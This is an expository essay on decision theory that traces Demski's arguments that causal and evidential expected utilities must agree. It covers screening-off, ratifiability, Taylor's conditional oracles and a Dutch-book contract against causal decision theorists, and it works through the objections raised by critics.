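Demski argued for restrictive CDT in a series of posts called *CDT=EDT?* before he had a Dutch-book argument for it. His summary of the series dates his change of mind to mid-2017, when he began to ask why he thought decision theory needed causality at all. He found reasons to reject every argument that had persuaded him it did, and found that EDT agents did not always behave as people claimed in problems like Newcomb's.

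"CDT=EDT" can mean that the two expectations are equal, so that cdt(a) = edt(a), or that agents following the two rules choose the same action. If the expectations are equal for every available action, the choices also match, apart from ties. But the choices can match even when the expectations differ. For example, an agent whose counterfactual values for two actions are 8 and 3, and whose conditional values are 10 and 5, chooses the first action under either rule. In Newcomb's problem, the two expectations are equal for the action an agent is sure it will take, but the rules still recommend different actions. An argument that proves equality only for the actions an agent actually takes therefore does not determine what the agent should do.

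### Knowing the causes of one's own action

In a causal graph, let K stand for the direct causes of the agent's action. Both expectations are then averages over the possible states k of those causes:

cdt(a) = Σ P(k) · E(U | a, k)

edt(a) = Σ P(k | a) · E(U | a, k)

Here cdt(a) uses the causal counterfactuals that the graph describes. The two sums differ only in their weights, because an EDT agent revises its opinion about the causes given the action and a causal decision theorist does not. But if the agent already knows which k is the case, both sums put all their weight on that k, so the expectations are equal. Knowledge of the causes "screens off" the action, meaning that the action provides no further evidence about anything upstream of it.

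Agents rarely know everything that moves them. In Newcomb's problem, a hidden common cause, the agent's algorithm, produces both the choice and the prediction. Demski's answer was that an agent does not need to know this whole history if it knows its own decision. He separated the decision from the action. The decision is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, and a random draw then picks the action. If the decision is the only direct cause of the action, knowing the decision is enough. His proof needs four assumptions:

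- The agent's probabilities fit the causal graph. Otherwise the two rules are working on different problems, and comparing their results is unfair.
- Every action has at least some small probability, so that all the conditional expectations exist.
- The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its actions, and the strategy still looks best in the light of that knowledge.
- The agent really carries out the strategy. Nothing except the decision influences the draw, and anything correlated with the result of the draw must be an effect of it.

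Under these assumptions, exactly the same mixed strategies are consistent for an EDT agent and a causal decision theorist. There may be several, and the two agents need not settle on the same one. Demski also gave a version for agents that know their strategy only approximately. The action is then weak evidence about the strategy, and the gap between the expectations shrinks as the agent's self-knowledge improves.

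This self-knowledge changes what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. With the same $1 and $10 boxes, suppose that the agent one-boxes with probability d. The predictor knows d but cannot foresee which action will be drawn, so it fills the large box with probability d. Since the agent also knows d, it learns nothing more about the box from seeing which action it takes. Its conditional expectation is 10d for one-boxing and 10d + 1 for two-boxing, the same values that physical counterfactuals give. Two-boxing is better at every d, so the only consistent strategy for an EDT agent with this much self-knowledge is to one-box as rarely as the second assumption allows.

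Now suppose that the predictor foresees the result of the draw in a fraction x of cases and otherwise relies on d. The large box is full with probability x + (1 − x)d if the agent one-boxes and (1 − x)d if it two-boxes. The expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 10x − 1, so an EDT agent one-boxes when x is above 0.1. The agent has a reason to one-box only if the predictor has information about the choice that the agent lacks, and not if the agent could have made the same prediction itself. For the same reason, an EDT agent that knows its strategy defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that uses different random numbers.

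Once x is above zero, the fourth assumption fails on the usual graph, because the contents of the box are correlated with the draw but are not an effect of it. Demski called this assumption the shakiest, but he tended to think that the usual graph is wrong for such problems. He proposed a "law of logical causality", under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that action. The full box then becomes an effect of one-boxing, and an agent that follows CDT in the broad sense also takes one box. This preserves the agreement by changing what counts as a cause, and a defender of physical causation has no reason to accept that change.

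A commenter raised a problem for the law itself. Two distant copies of a deterministic agent receive the same information, and each is unsure what it will do. Their actions are perfectly correlated, but the two actions cannot each cause the other. Demski replied that each copy should think of itself as controlling the other. That may be reasonable from each copy's point of view, but it means giving up on a single causal graph that describes them both.

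The result also depends on Demski's agents comparing actions rather than strategies. An agent facing the predictor who knows only d expects 10d + (1 − d) = 1 + 9d conditional on following strategy d, which is highest when it always one-boxes. So an EDT agent that could evaluate its strategies this way would one-box after all. Demski defended comparing actions by arguing that an agent cannot know which strategy it follows and also have well-defined expectations conditional on following a different one.

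He at first concluded that agents capable of introspection have basically one notion of counterfactual. He admitted that this notion was not a good one for Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma, and thought those problems needed other tools, such as updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. He later became much less optimistic about this line of argument because of XOR Blackmail, a puzzle in which a predictor's decision to send a demand for money depends partly on whether the agent would pay. His framework could not express the puzzle, which seemed to involve a natural notion of causality that an EDT agent could not learn by experiment.

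### Ratifiable decisions

The third assumption has a longer history. In a later edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen action still looks best to the agent when it supposes that it has made that decision. In the original Newcomb's problem, an agent that supposes it has decided to one-box infers that the large box is full. Taking both boxes would then bring $11 instead of $10, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If the agent supposes it has decided to two-box, it infers that the large box is empty. Taking both boxes then brings $1 instead of nothing, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

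Jeffrey proposed the condition to bring EDT into line with causal decision theory where the two disagreed. Demski reached it from the other direction. He had been looking for a rule that uses all the evidence an agent's choice provides without confusing evidence with influence, and arrived at this requirement for a chosen action a*:

a* must be among the actions a that maximise E(U | do(a)), calculated after learning that a* is the choice.

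He then recognised it as ratifiability. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms had shown that, on a reasonable reading, Jeffrey's condition selects the actions that are best according to causal decision theory once the agent has updated on which action it will choose. Demski thought this might be the only reasonable reading.

Some problems have no ratifiable action. In Death in Damascus, a man who decides on either city learns that Death is going there and would rather be in the other. A mixed strategy can be ratifiable, however. If he goes to each city with probability ½ and Death can foresee the strategy but not the draw, neither city looks better. A standard fixed-point theorem from game theory guarantees that problems like this have such an equilibrium. Joyce has also defended mixed equilibria for causal decision theory, partly by separating what the theory requires an agent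 to believe from what it requires the agent to do.

If Death also foresees the draw, the same strategy is still an equilibrium under causal decision theory, but the two expectations remain ½ and 0. Ratifiability alone therefore does not make the expectations equal. The agent also needs a source of randomness that nobody else can predict.

### Christiano's simple argument

Screening-off shows that the two expectations often coincide, but it doesn't settle which to trust when they differ. In *EDT vs CDT*, Paul Christiano (2018) offered what Demski calls a "simple argument" for trusting the conditional one. Suppose an agent has two options, L and R. From its own point of view, either it picks L and expects outcomes with probabilities P(o | L), or it picks R and expects them with probabilities P(o | R). Choosing between L and R means choosing between these two sets of prospects, so the agent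 should take the one with the higher expected utility. It never expects to face the prospects given by P(o | do(L)) where these differ from P(o | L), so they have no obvious place in the decision.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this except the last step. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem agrees that she expects $1, and that she would have expected $10 on learning that she had taken one. She denies that she can infer from this what taking one box would achieve. Given the argument, however, she needs to justify ranking actions by prospects that she does not expect to get from any action she takes.

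The argument also depends on which events count as "picks L". A commenter on one of Demski's later posts imagined a button that an agent would probably press only during a seizure, much like the agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray hits it. The conditional expectation for pressing the button then includes the harm of the seizure. The commenter noted that the problem disappears if the agent knows all the direct causes of its action, which is the screening-off condition again.

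In the extreme case where the agent is certain that it will not press the button, the conditional expectation is undefined. Christiano (2018) acknowledged in *EDT vs CDT 2* that his earlier post had left out this argument for CDT.

### Limits instead of exploration

Demski's proof avoided conditioning on impossible events by making every action possible. Taylor removed this requirement in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018). She started from an agent that always takes the $5 because it expects something bad from the $10, and noticed that this arrangement is extremely unstable. If the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability, its conditional expectations become exactly 10 and 5, and it takes the $10.

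Her construction uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The agent asks whether it is more likely to succeed conditional on one action or on the other, and takes the better one. An ordinary oracle could give any answer about an action with probability zero. Taylor ruled out the bad answers in stages:

1. Take a probability distribution over oracles in which every possible oracle has some positive probability. The agent's answers then vary, so both actions have positive probability.
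2. Require accurate answers to questions about this distribution. In the five-and-ten problem, the accurate answer is always that the $10 is better.
3. Let the distributions approach a limit in which some oracles may have probability zero, and keep only answers that are limits of the accurate ones (or mixtures of such limits).
4. Require the limiting distribution to give accurate answers about itself in this sense.

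Taylor proved that such a distribution always exists and that an agent using it takes the $10 with probability one. She compared it to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where a strategy must still be sensible if players have a tiny probability of making mistakes. Unlike an agent with forced exploration, her agent never has to take the $5.

The method is less reliable when several choices are involved. In the comments on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor described two agents acting in sequence, which she had used to represent one agent with three options. The first can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. The second agent can get stuck on ½ because, in the distributions leading up to the limit, "the second agent chooses 1" and "the first agent ends the game" are both rare but can mostly happen together.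 If they do, the second agent expects 0 conditional on choosing 1. Taylor considered it a serious problem that the result depends on a threat that is never carried out.

Demski used her method to drop his second assumption. If conditional expectations for impossible actions are limits of this kind, the screening-off argument applies to them too. But the limit guarantees only that an expectation exists. If the nearby cases in which an agent takes an action are mostly malfunctions, the limit describes what happens when the agent malfunctions, as the conditional expectation did in the seizure example.

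### Counterfactuals that experience contradicts

An agent that does not know its situation well has to learn what its actions lead to. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, started from the requirement that supposing something that is true should give true results, which later became the axiom of permissive CDT. For a learning agent, he turned this into the long-run principle that nobody should be able to correct the agent's counterfactuals systematically. If the agent repeatedly meets similar situations, what it expects from the action it takes should not keep differing from what it gets. He modelled this standard on that of logical induction.

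His example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails, and an opponent who sees the pick makes sure it pays 0. According to the agent's counterfactuals, the other side would have paid 1. As in Death in Damascus, the agent leans towards whichever side it least expects to pick, so its behaviour comes to look random. The value it assigns to each side approaches ½, although it receives 0 every time.

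Suppose the agent can also decline to play and receive ¼. A causal agent that trusts these counterfactuals keeps playing because ½ is more than ¼. An agent that uses conditional expectations values each pick at 0 and takes the ¼. The causal agent also knows that its expected payoff conditional on either pick is 0, but its rule doesn't use that number.

Eisenstat tends to call such an environment unfair, because it punishes whatever the agent does. Demski blamed the counterfactuals. In his view, if the opponent sees every pick, it is false that the other side would have paid 1. The option of declining supports Demski to some extent, because an agent could do well by declining and this one still does not. A defender of physical counterfactuals could reply that ½ was a reasonable estimate for a coin the agent had not yet picked, but this becomes hard to maintain after a thousand payoffs of 0.

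Unlike forced exploration, the principle does not require an agent to try every action. It does not apply to any action that the agent stops taking, because no results then contradict the agent's expectations.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) turned the idea into a test that an algorithm can apply. In asymptotic decision theory, the subject of the post, an agent chooses among several models of how its actions lead to payoffs. Suppose the agent plays chicken against a copy of itself, and one bad model predicts that the other driver will often swerve. An agent using this model drives straight, but its copy uses the same model and does the same, so they crash. The payoff conditional on using the model is therefore much lower than the model predicts.

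Simply replacing the predicted payoff with the conditional one would be risky. A rich trader in the agent's internal market could bet that a good model will do badly if used. The agent would then avoid the model and the bets would be called off, so the trader could repeat this forever without losing money. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* solves this by multiplying the gap between the two payoffs by the probability that the agent uses the model, and rejecting the model if the result is too large. A gap of 0.5 counts for 0.2 if the agent uses the model 40% of the time, but for only 0.0005 if it uses it once in a thousand times. With this test, the agent's average loss per round, compared with using the true model, goes to zero. The proof assumes that the list of models is fixed and finite, that it includes the true model, that the true model passes the test, and that the agent learns to predict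 its payoffs accurately.

### When an agent trusts its own choices

Another argument for agreement is based on whether an agent would prefer to have some other procedure make its choices. Eisenstat proved a theorem about this for agents based on logical induction, and Alex Appel wrote it up. In the theorem's setting, utility is a known, computable function of the agent's whole sequence of actions, and actions further in the future matter less and less. The agent remembers its past actions and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

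The crucial assumption is that the agent learns to expect the same utility from "whatever I do next" as from the specific action it in fact takes. This must remain true even if something had tampered with a fixed number of its recent actions. Let B be any other procedure that a reasonably fast program can run. For a single step, the proof goes as follows:

1. By the assumption, the expected utility of the agent's own unspecified choice approaches that of the specific action it takes.
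2. That is at least as high as the expected utility of the specific action B would take, because the agent picks the maximum.
3. The agent can work out what B does, so the expected utility of B's specific action approaches that of "whatever B does".

So in the limit, the agent does not expect to gain by letting B choose. Repeating the reasoning extends this result to any fixed number of steps. The unfair game of matching pennies violates the assumption, because the agent expects 0 from "whatever I do next" and ½ from either specific pick.

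Demski pointed out that the assumption holds if the agent can predict its own action, but nobody can design an agent that always does so. For example, someone might offer the agent $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected the action it takes, which rewards unpredictability. The assumption also holds if cdt(a) = edt(a) for every action the agent might take. Those actions must then have nearly equal values, because otherwise the agent would know which one it would choose. The value of an unspecified choice therefore equals the value of any one of them.

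Equality is therefore sufficient but not necessary for Eisenstat's assumption. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions and its counterfactual value for both is 0.5, while the conditional values are 0.3 and 0.7. The average of the conditional values is 0.5, so the assumption holds even though both counterfactual values differ from the conditional ones. Demski found such a coincidence odd but had no strong argument against it.

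The theorem also covers only sequences of actions, so it does not show that the agent would keep its own decision rule. An agent that does not envy another agent's actions may still want to rewrite itself, for example because its payoff depends on what it would have done in some other situation. Since utility depends only on the actions themselves, the setting cannot include a predictor, and Appel noted that an agent in it learns to two-box. The alternative procedure must also be simple enough for the agent to simulate in advance. Appel had a very preliminary result on self-modification that began from a similar assumption, which Demski took as a sign that the connection might hold in a more general setting.

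Neither the learning argument nor Eisenstat's theorem requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree for actions that the agent never takes. Demski considered extending Taylor's method to causal agents by defining them, too, as limits of agents that take every action with some probability. This would require agreement for untaken actions as well, but he had no independent reason to require causal agents to be such limits. He also wondered whether a bookmaker could profit from the expectations that experience keeps contradicting. At first he found only side bets that made the agent look peculiar, but he later added a note to the post saying that a full Dutch book was possible.

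## The Dutch book against counterfactuals that differ from conditionals

Demski published the full Dutch book in January 2019, in a short post called *Dutch-Booking CDT*. It works against an agent that uses counterfactual expectations to evaluate its options while choosing, but bets according to its ordinary beliefs before and after the choice. If the two sets of expectations disagree about an action, the agent will price the same bet differently at different times, so a bookmaker can sell it the bet at the high price and buy it back at the low one.

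### A side bet on escaping Death

Demski's example is Death in Damascus. The man goes to each city with probability ½, so his physical counterfactuals give him an even chance of survival wherever he goes, although he is certain that Death will be there. The bookmaker makes two offers:

- Along with a city, the man can choose a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He now has four options: stay or ride, each with or without the bet.
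- Straight after he acts, before he sees whether Death is there, he can take 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives.

The side bet is part of the action, so the man evaluates it with his counterfactuals. They give him an even chance of winning 3, which is worth 1.5, so he pays 1 for the bet. Once he has acted, he has no action left to suppose and relies on his belief that Death is in the city he chose. He therefore sees no chance of having to pay the 3, and he takes the 0.5. The two payments of 3 cancel whether he lives or dies, so he has paid 1 and received 0.5, a sure loss of 0.5.

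Would a man who foresaw the second offer refuse the side bet? The table gives only the value of the bets and excludes the value of survival.

| Side bet | Later offer | Expected value while choosing | Result if Death predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it | Refuses it | +0.5 | −1 |
| Takes it | Takes it | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refuses it | Refuses it | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses it | Takes it | −1 | +0.5 |

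The man would most like to take the side bet and then refuse the later offer. But he knows he will accept the later offer, and the bookmaker makes it whether or not he took the side bet. His options are therefore worth −0.5 with the side bet and −1 without it, so he still prefers the side bet by 0.5. If the bookmaker made the later offer only if he had taken the side bet, he could refuse the side bet and break even.

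An EDT agent ends up in the last row. It assigns no value to a bet on survival, so it refuses the bet and then collects 0.5 for a promise it never has to keep. The bookmaker therefore profits only from agents whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ.

In a follow-up question, *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski called this a rough sketch and asked which assumptions would turn it into a general theorem. A commenter wanted a more practical example, because Death in Damascus needs a predictor who can read minds, and proposed a game in which many similar agents each answer "Sensible" or "Exceptional". Answering "Sensible" earns $1. Everyone in the majority then loses $2, and everyone in the minority gains $2. Agents that treat their own answer as independent of everyone else's think they can avoid the majority, but they tend to end up in it together because they reason alike.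 If they all answer "Sensible", each loses $1 overall.

Such agents would often lose this game, but it is not a Dutch book. The house makes money only if more than two thirds of the agents answer "Sensible" or more than three fifths answer "Exceptional". The commenter accepted that the answers might spread out evenly after enough rounds, and then the house would lose.

### Bets that change the choice

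Diffractor, a commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, found a case that the first version could not handle. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. It loses another 1,000 if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The agent almost never goes right unless a ray has hit it, so its conditional expectation for going right is about −1,010, while its counterfactual expectation is about −10.

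To profit from this gap as he did in Damascus, the bookmaker needs the agent to go right. He might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray has hit it. With the bet, going right is worth +1, which beats going left. But the agent then goes right on purpose, so going right is no longer a sign of damage, and the gap disappears. Diffractor concluded that the argument worked for Death in Damascus but not for every case where the two expectations differ.

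Demski replied by reversing the order of the bets. He set the probability of a ray at one in a million and made deliberate experiments much rarer. Before the decision, the agent can pay one millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if a ray hits and the agent goes right. Under its ordinary beliefs, the ticket is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it. While choosing, it can sell the ticket for a tenth of a millionth. It intends to go left, which would make the ticket worthless, so it sells. It loses nine tenths of a millionth overall, and the bets never make going right attractive.

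The sum is tiny, but by the classical standard any sure loss is a failure of rationality. Demski thought the trick would generalise well.

### The revised contract

The general version followed in June 2020. Another LessWrong user reposted it that October because a software fault seemed to have kept it off the site's front page. Caspar Oesterheld, who had corresponded with Demski about the first version, was working on similar ideas. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents another Dutch book against causal decision theory.

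Take any decision problem and any action a for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ. Suppose the agent gives a some positive probability P(a) just before it chooses. Let U be the utility the agent gets in the original problem, leaving out any bets. Let s be +1 if cdt(a) is the larger of the two expectations and −1 if edt(a) is. The bookmaker writes a contract B:

If the agent takes a, the seller pays the buyer s · (cdt(a) − U). Otherwise nobody pays anything.

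Here cdt(a) is a fixed number written into the contract. If the payment is negative, the buyer pays the seller. The buyer of B is betting that the counterfactual expectation is wrong and that U will differ from it in the direction of the conditional expectation.

Shortly before the decision, the bookmaker offers to sell the agent B for 2d. Then, as part of the decision, he offers to buy it back for d. The agent can now take each original action while either keeping B or selling it back.

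1. Before the decision, the agent bets on its ordinary beliefs. With probability P(a) it will take a, and in that case it expects U to be edt(a). So B is worth P(a) · s · (cdt(a) − edt(a)), which equals P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|. This is positive, so the agent buys as long as 2d is smaller.
2. During the decision, the agent considers taking a. It now expects U to be cdt(a), so it expects B to pay s · (cdt(a) − cdt(a)), which is 0. It would rather have d.
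3. If it considers any other action, B pays nothing, because the condition fails. Again it would rather have d.
4. So whichever action looks best, the version in which the agent sells B looks better by d. It has paid 2d and received d, and B is back with the bookmaker. The agent is down d whatever it does and whatever U turns out to be.

The argument depends on the agent changing how it evaluates bets between steps 1 and 2, even though it learns nothing new between the two offers. Demski explained to a commenter that rational agents generally bet according to their beliefs. If the agent doesn't think of an early bet as intervening in the situation, it will price the bet with its ordinary probabilities. But when it must answer an offer as part of its choice, the answer is part of the action, and an agent that follows CDT in the broad sense evaluates actions with its counterfactuals.

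The contract also avoids Diffractor's problem, because the bets do not change which action looks best. During the decision, B is worth nothing under every action, and selling it adds the same d to each. In the cosmic-ray case, the gap is 1,000 and the probability of going right is about one in a million, so B is worth about 0.001 beforehand. The agent could pay 0.0002 for it and sell it for 0.0001, while still preferring left to right by 10. Critics later questioned several premises, including whether the agent has sold B in the rare case where a ray sends it right.

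An agent that foresees the resale might refuse to buy B, since buying at 2d and selling at d loses d. The bookmaker can prevent this with the device from the first version, offering d to anyone who will take the seller's side of B, whether or not they bought it earlier. An agent that has not bought B will accept this too, since B looks worthless at that moment. Beforehand, the agent therefore expects skipping the purchase to yield d − P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, which is worse than −d, so it buys.

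The factor of two in the price is only a convenience. Since the agent will sell B for any positive amount, the bookmaker can charge nearly its full value and pay almost nothing to buy it back. He can therefore extract any amount below P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

### The contract in Newcomb's problem

In the version with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one, suppose the predictor is perfect and an agent with physical counterfactuals gives itself probability p = 0.5 of one-boxing (action a). The counterfactual expectation for a is 10p = 5, and the conditional expectation is 10. Because the conditional expectation is larger, s = −1, and B pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes.

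Before the decision, the agent expects B to pay 10 − 5 = 5 if it one-boxes, and it gives one-boxing probability 0.5, so B is worth 2.5. With d = 0.1, the bookmaker asks only 0.2 for it. During the decision, the agent holds the contents of the large box fixed. If it one-boxed, B would pay 5 if the box is full and −5 if it is empty, which the agent thinks equally likely. If it two-boxed, B would pay nothing. B's expected value is therefore 0 for either action, and the agent prefers 0.1 in cash.

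| Option | Expected value while choosing | Payoff if the predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| One-box and keep B | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| One-box and sell B | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Two-box and keep B | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Two-box and sell B | 5.9 | 0.9 |

The agent two-boxes, sells B and ends up with $0.90. Without the bookmaker it would have had $1. If it had somehow one-boxed and sold B, it would have had $9.90 instead of $10. The loss is $0.10 in both cases. A two-boxer can blame the predictor for the $9 that one-boxers say two-boxers forgo, but this $0.10 is a separate loss, which the agent incurred by buying B and selling it back for half the price.

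The contract works just as well on two-boxing. Its counterfactual expectation is 6 and its conditional expectation is 1, so a contract that pays 6 − U if the agent two-boxes is again worth 0.5 · 5 = 2.5 beforehand and nothing during the decision. For any p, a contract on either action is worth 10p(1 − p):

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Value of B before the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
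| 0.01 | 0.099 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 |

The example therefore works only if the agent is unsure of its choice. This limits the example, because physical counterfactuals favour two-boxing by 1 at every p. An agent that fully understood its own reasoning would be certain to two-box, so the bookmaker could not sell it anything.

Death in Damascus is a better case for Demski than Newcomb's problem. Its uncertainty is less artificial, because the man's own decision rule keeps him at q = 0.5. The two expectations for going to Aleppo then differ by 0.5, so a contract on going there is worth 0.25.

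### What the argument establishes

If the premises hold, cdt(a) must equal edt(a) for every action to which the agent gives positive probability just before choosing. When P(a) = 0, the argument fails because edt(a) is undefined and, even if someone supplied a value for it, B would be worth nothing at any price. When P(a) = 1, the requirement holds but adds little, because the axiom of permissive CDT already guarantees that supposing something the agent is sure of changes nothing.

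When an agent is unsure what it will do, its counterfactual expectations must equal its conditional expectations exactly. With p = 0.8, the axiom of permissive CDT allowed one-boxing to be worth anything from 8 to 10 and two-boxing anything from 1 to 9. The Dutch book argument allows only 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. An agent that is unsure what it will do and fully trusts the predictor therefore cannot rationally believe the physical counterfactuals.

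By the classical standard of rationality, a gap for an action with probability one in a million is as irrational as any other, but logical induction allows limited losses. Since the possible loss shrinks with P(a), Demski suggested that a theory for agents with limited computing power might allow larger and longer-lasting gaps for unlikely actions. He expected, but had not proved, that the gap would shrink towards zero if an agent met similar problems repeatedly and the action's probability never fell below some fixed level.

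Demski saw the contract as a way to make Christiano's simple argument precise. The contract attaches money to the difference between the prospects a causal decision theorist uses to rank her actions and the prospects she expects to face, so she has to explain why she bought it.

When every available action has positive probability, an agent that meets the requirement ranks its actions as EDT does and one-boxes against a perfect predictor. This does not show that EDT is the right rule. CDT in the broad sense is more general, because it can still assign a value to an action that the agent is certain not to take. The requirement also constrains only the values, not how the agent arrives at them. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski relies on this to keep counterfactuals that match the conditional expectations without being calculated from them, which he needs for the Troll Bridge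 problem.

The argument also does not determine which of the two expectations should change. In Newcomb's problem, the conditional expectations follow directly from trusting the predictor, so the counterfactual ones are the natural candidates for revision. The choice is less clear in the cosmic-ray case. The two expectations could agree at −1,010, which would mean that the agent thinks going right would be a disaster because it goes right only when damaged. They could also agree at −10, but then the agent would have to stop treating a move to the right as a sign of damage. The second option seems to describe the path more accurately, but either would avoid the Dutch book.

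### A consequence for timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory ranks actions by logical counterfactuals, so it counts as CDT in the broad sense and the Dutch book argument applies to it. But the Dutch book can't exploit it when the predictor is perfect, because it then values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, which are the conditional values.

The problem arises when a good predictor knows no more than the agent about what the agent will choose. If both know the probability p that the agent one-boxes and neither can foresee the random draw, the conditional expectations are 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 1 for two-boxing, as in the screening-off argument.

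To one-box deliberately, an agent following timeless decision theory must give one-boxing the higher counterfactual value. At least one of its two counterfactual values must then differ from the corresponding conditional value, and the bookmaker can base his contract on that action. Suppose p = 0.5 and the agent still values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, because it imagines the prediction changing along with its output. The conditional value of one-boxing is only 5. A contract that pays 10 − U if the agent one-boxes is therefore worth 2.5 to it beforehand and nothing while it chooses. These are the numbers from the earlier example with the two expectations swapped, and the agent loses 0.1 in the same way.

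Demski concluded that timeless decision theory must either two-box against such predictors or be open to the Dutch book, and he called this unfortunate. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma between copies that know their own probabilities and draw different random numbers, because a timeless agent that cooperates there has counterfactual values that differ from the conditional ones.

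His conclusion also requires the agent to be unsure of its choice. If the agent is certain that it will one-box, then p = 1 and the predictor always fills the large box. The agent values one-boxing at 10 under either expectation. It may also believe that two-boxing would have brought only $1, but no contract can make it lose money because of that belief, since the agent assigns two-boxing zero probability.

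## Objections to the Dutch book, premise by premise

The Dutch book argument assumes that the bookmaker can bet on an action that has positive probability just before the agent chooses, and critics attacked this premise first. An agent that can work out its choice in advance is protected, because the bookmaker can't profit from an action with zero probability. The argument also assumes that the bets leave the rest of the decision problem unchanged, that the agent uses its ordinary beliefs to value early bets and its counterfactuals to value later ones, and that a sure loss shows a fault in the counterfactuals.

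### Agents that know what they will do

An agent that follows a fixed rule knows how it evaluates its actions and that it takes the best one, so it seems able to work out what it will do. If so, the bookmaker has no bet to sell the agent.

Demski agreed that his argument does not apply to such an agent. But he pointed out that a causal decision theorist who relies on this reply can no longer say that the man in Damascus gives each city probability ½. The man would have to be certain of one city, and as soon as he was, the other would look safer. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* thought that an agent in this position might deliberate forever without choosing a city, because whenever it was about to act, it would treat that fact as new evidence and reconsider. Such an agent would lose nothing to the bookmaker.

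Demski considered three ways to justify assuming that an agent is unsure which action it will take. He had often appealed to forced exploration, though he had come to like this less. He also suggested combining the chicken rule, under which a sound agent cannot prove that it will avoid an action, with the principle that an agent should not give probability zero to anything it has not refuted. The third way was simply to require agents to regard all their options as open. He described all of this as speculation about how widely the argument applies.

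Alex Mennen, another commenter, replied that the argument depends on where the uncertainty comes from, and that it fails for two obvious sources. The first is forced exploration. Suppose an agent with physical counterfactuals intends to two-box in Newcomb's problem, but a random device forces it to one-box 1% of the time. The perfect predictor foresees what the device will do, so one-boxing has a counterfactual expectation of 0.1 and a conditional expectation of 10. The bookmaker's contract pays U − 0.1 if the agent one-boxes, so it is worth 0.01 · 9.9 = 0.099 beforehand. The bookmaker sells it for 0.02 and offers to buy it back for 0.01.

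| What happens | Probability | Contract | Result of the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent two-boxes as intended | 0.99 | Sold back | −0.01 |
| The device makes the agent one-box | 0.01 | Kept | +9.88 |

The agent gains about 0.089 on average. It sells the contract only when the contract is worthless, so it has not sold it in the one case where the contract pays.

Mennen also considered an agent that can decide separately what to do with the contract if the device takes over. This agent would still keep the contract. The figure of 0.1 is what the agent would expect if it one-boxed intentionally. It is the wrong figure when the device overrules the agent's intention, because the agent then knows that the predictor has filled the large box.

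Mennen's second source of uncertainty is information that the agent will receive before it chooses. Suppose an agent will hear a perfect forecast and then decide whether to hold a picnic, which is worth 5 in dry weather and −5 in rain. Staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of rain is 50%. If the agent held the picnic whatever the forecast, its expected utility would be 0. But it will hold the picnic only if the forecast is for dry weather, so its expected utility conditional on holding it is 5. A contract that pays U if the picnic takes place is therefore worth 2.5 today. If the forecast is for dry weather, the agent keeps the contract and collects 5. If the forecast is for rain, the agent stays at home and sells a worthless contract. The bookmaker has no sure profit, and the gap between the two expectations does not show that the agent is irrational.

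The bookmaker could instead write the contract in terms of the counterfactual expectation the agent will have after the forecast. But if the agent then holds the picnic, that expectation and U are both 5, so the contract pays nothing. The agent can see this in advance and will not buy it.

Demski's argument therefore needs uncertainty that lasts until the moment of choice and comes from neither outside interference nor missing evidence. He thought limits on reasoning would provide it. An agent based on logical induction may follow a deterministic procedure and still not know exactly what its expectations will be, so it does not know which action will have the highest one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a short philosophical post, similarly suggests that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even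 if the agent uses no randomness. If that is right, agents will sometimes be unable to predict themselves.

Demski had a different answer for the agent that explores. He conceded that this agent escapes the Dutch book, but only because it does not fully follow causal decision theory, which recommends selling the contract whichever action the agent takes. If the agent always followed that advice, it would lose every time. He argued that a decision theory has to give good advice to all kinds of agents, including those unsure what they will do.

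Causal decision theorists themselves often test a decision theory on situations that an agent following it might never be in. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The problem is a standard objection to EDT, though it is hard to see how an agent that fully understood its own decision rule could be in that situation. Nate Soares rejects such tests, arguing that "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". He seems to mean that a good decision procedure prevents some situations from arising, so it is unfair to judge it by what it recommends in them.

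Demski's answer works only if forced one-boxing counts as an action the theory makes recommendations about. The commenter who described the seizure button proposed counting only the decision procedure's output as the agent's action and treating the seizure as a random event in the environment. On this view, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing and selling the contract, but nothing for when the device takes over. The Dutch book then fails against exploring agents but still works against agents that are unsure because they haven't finished thinking.

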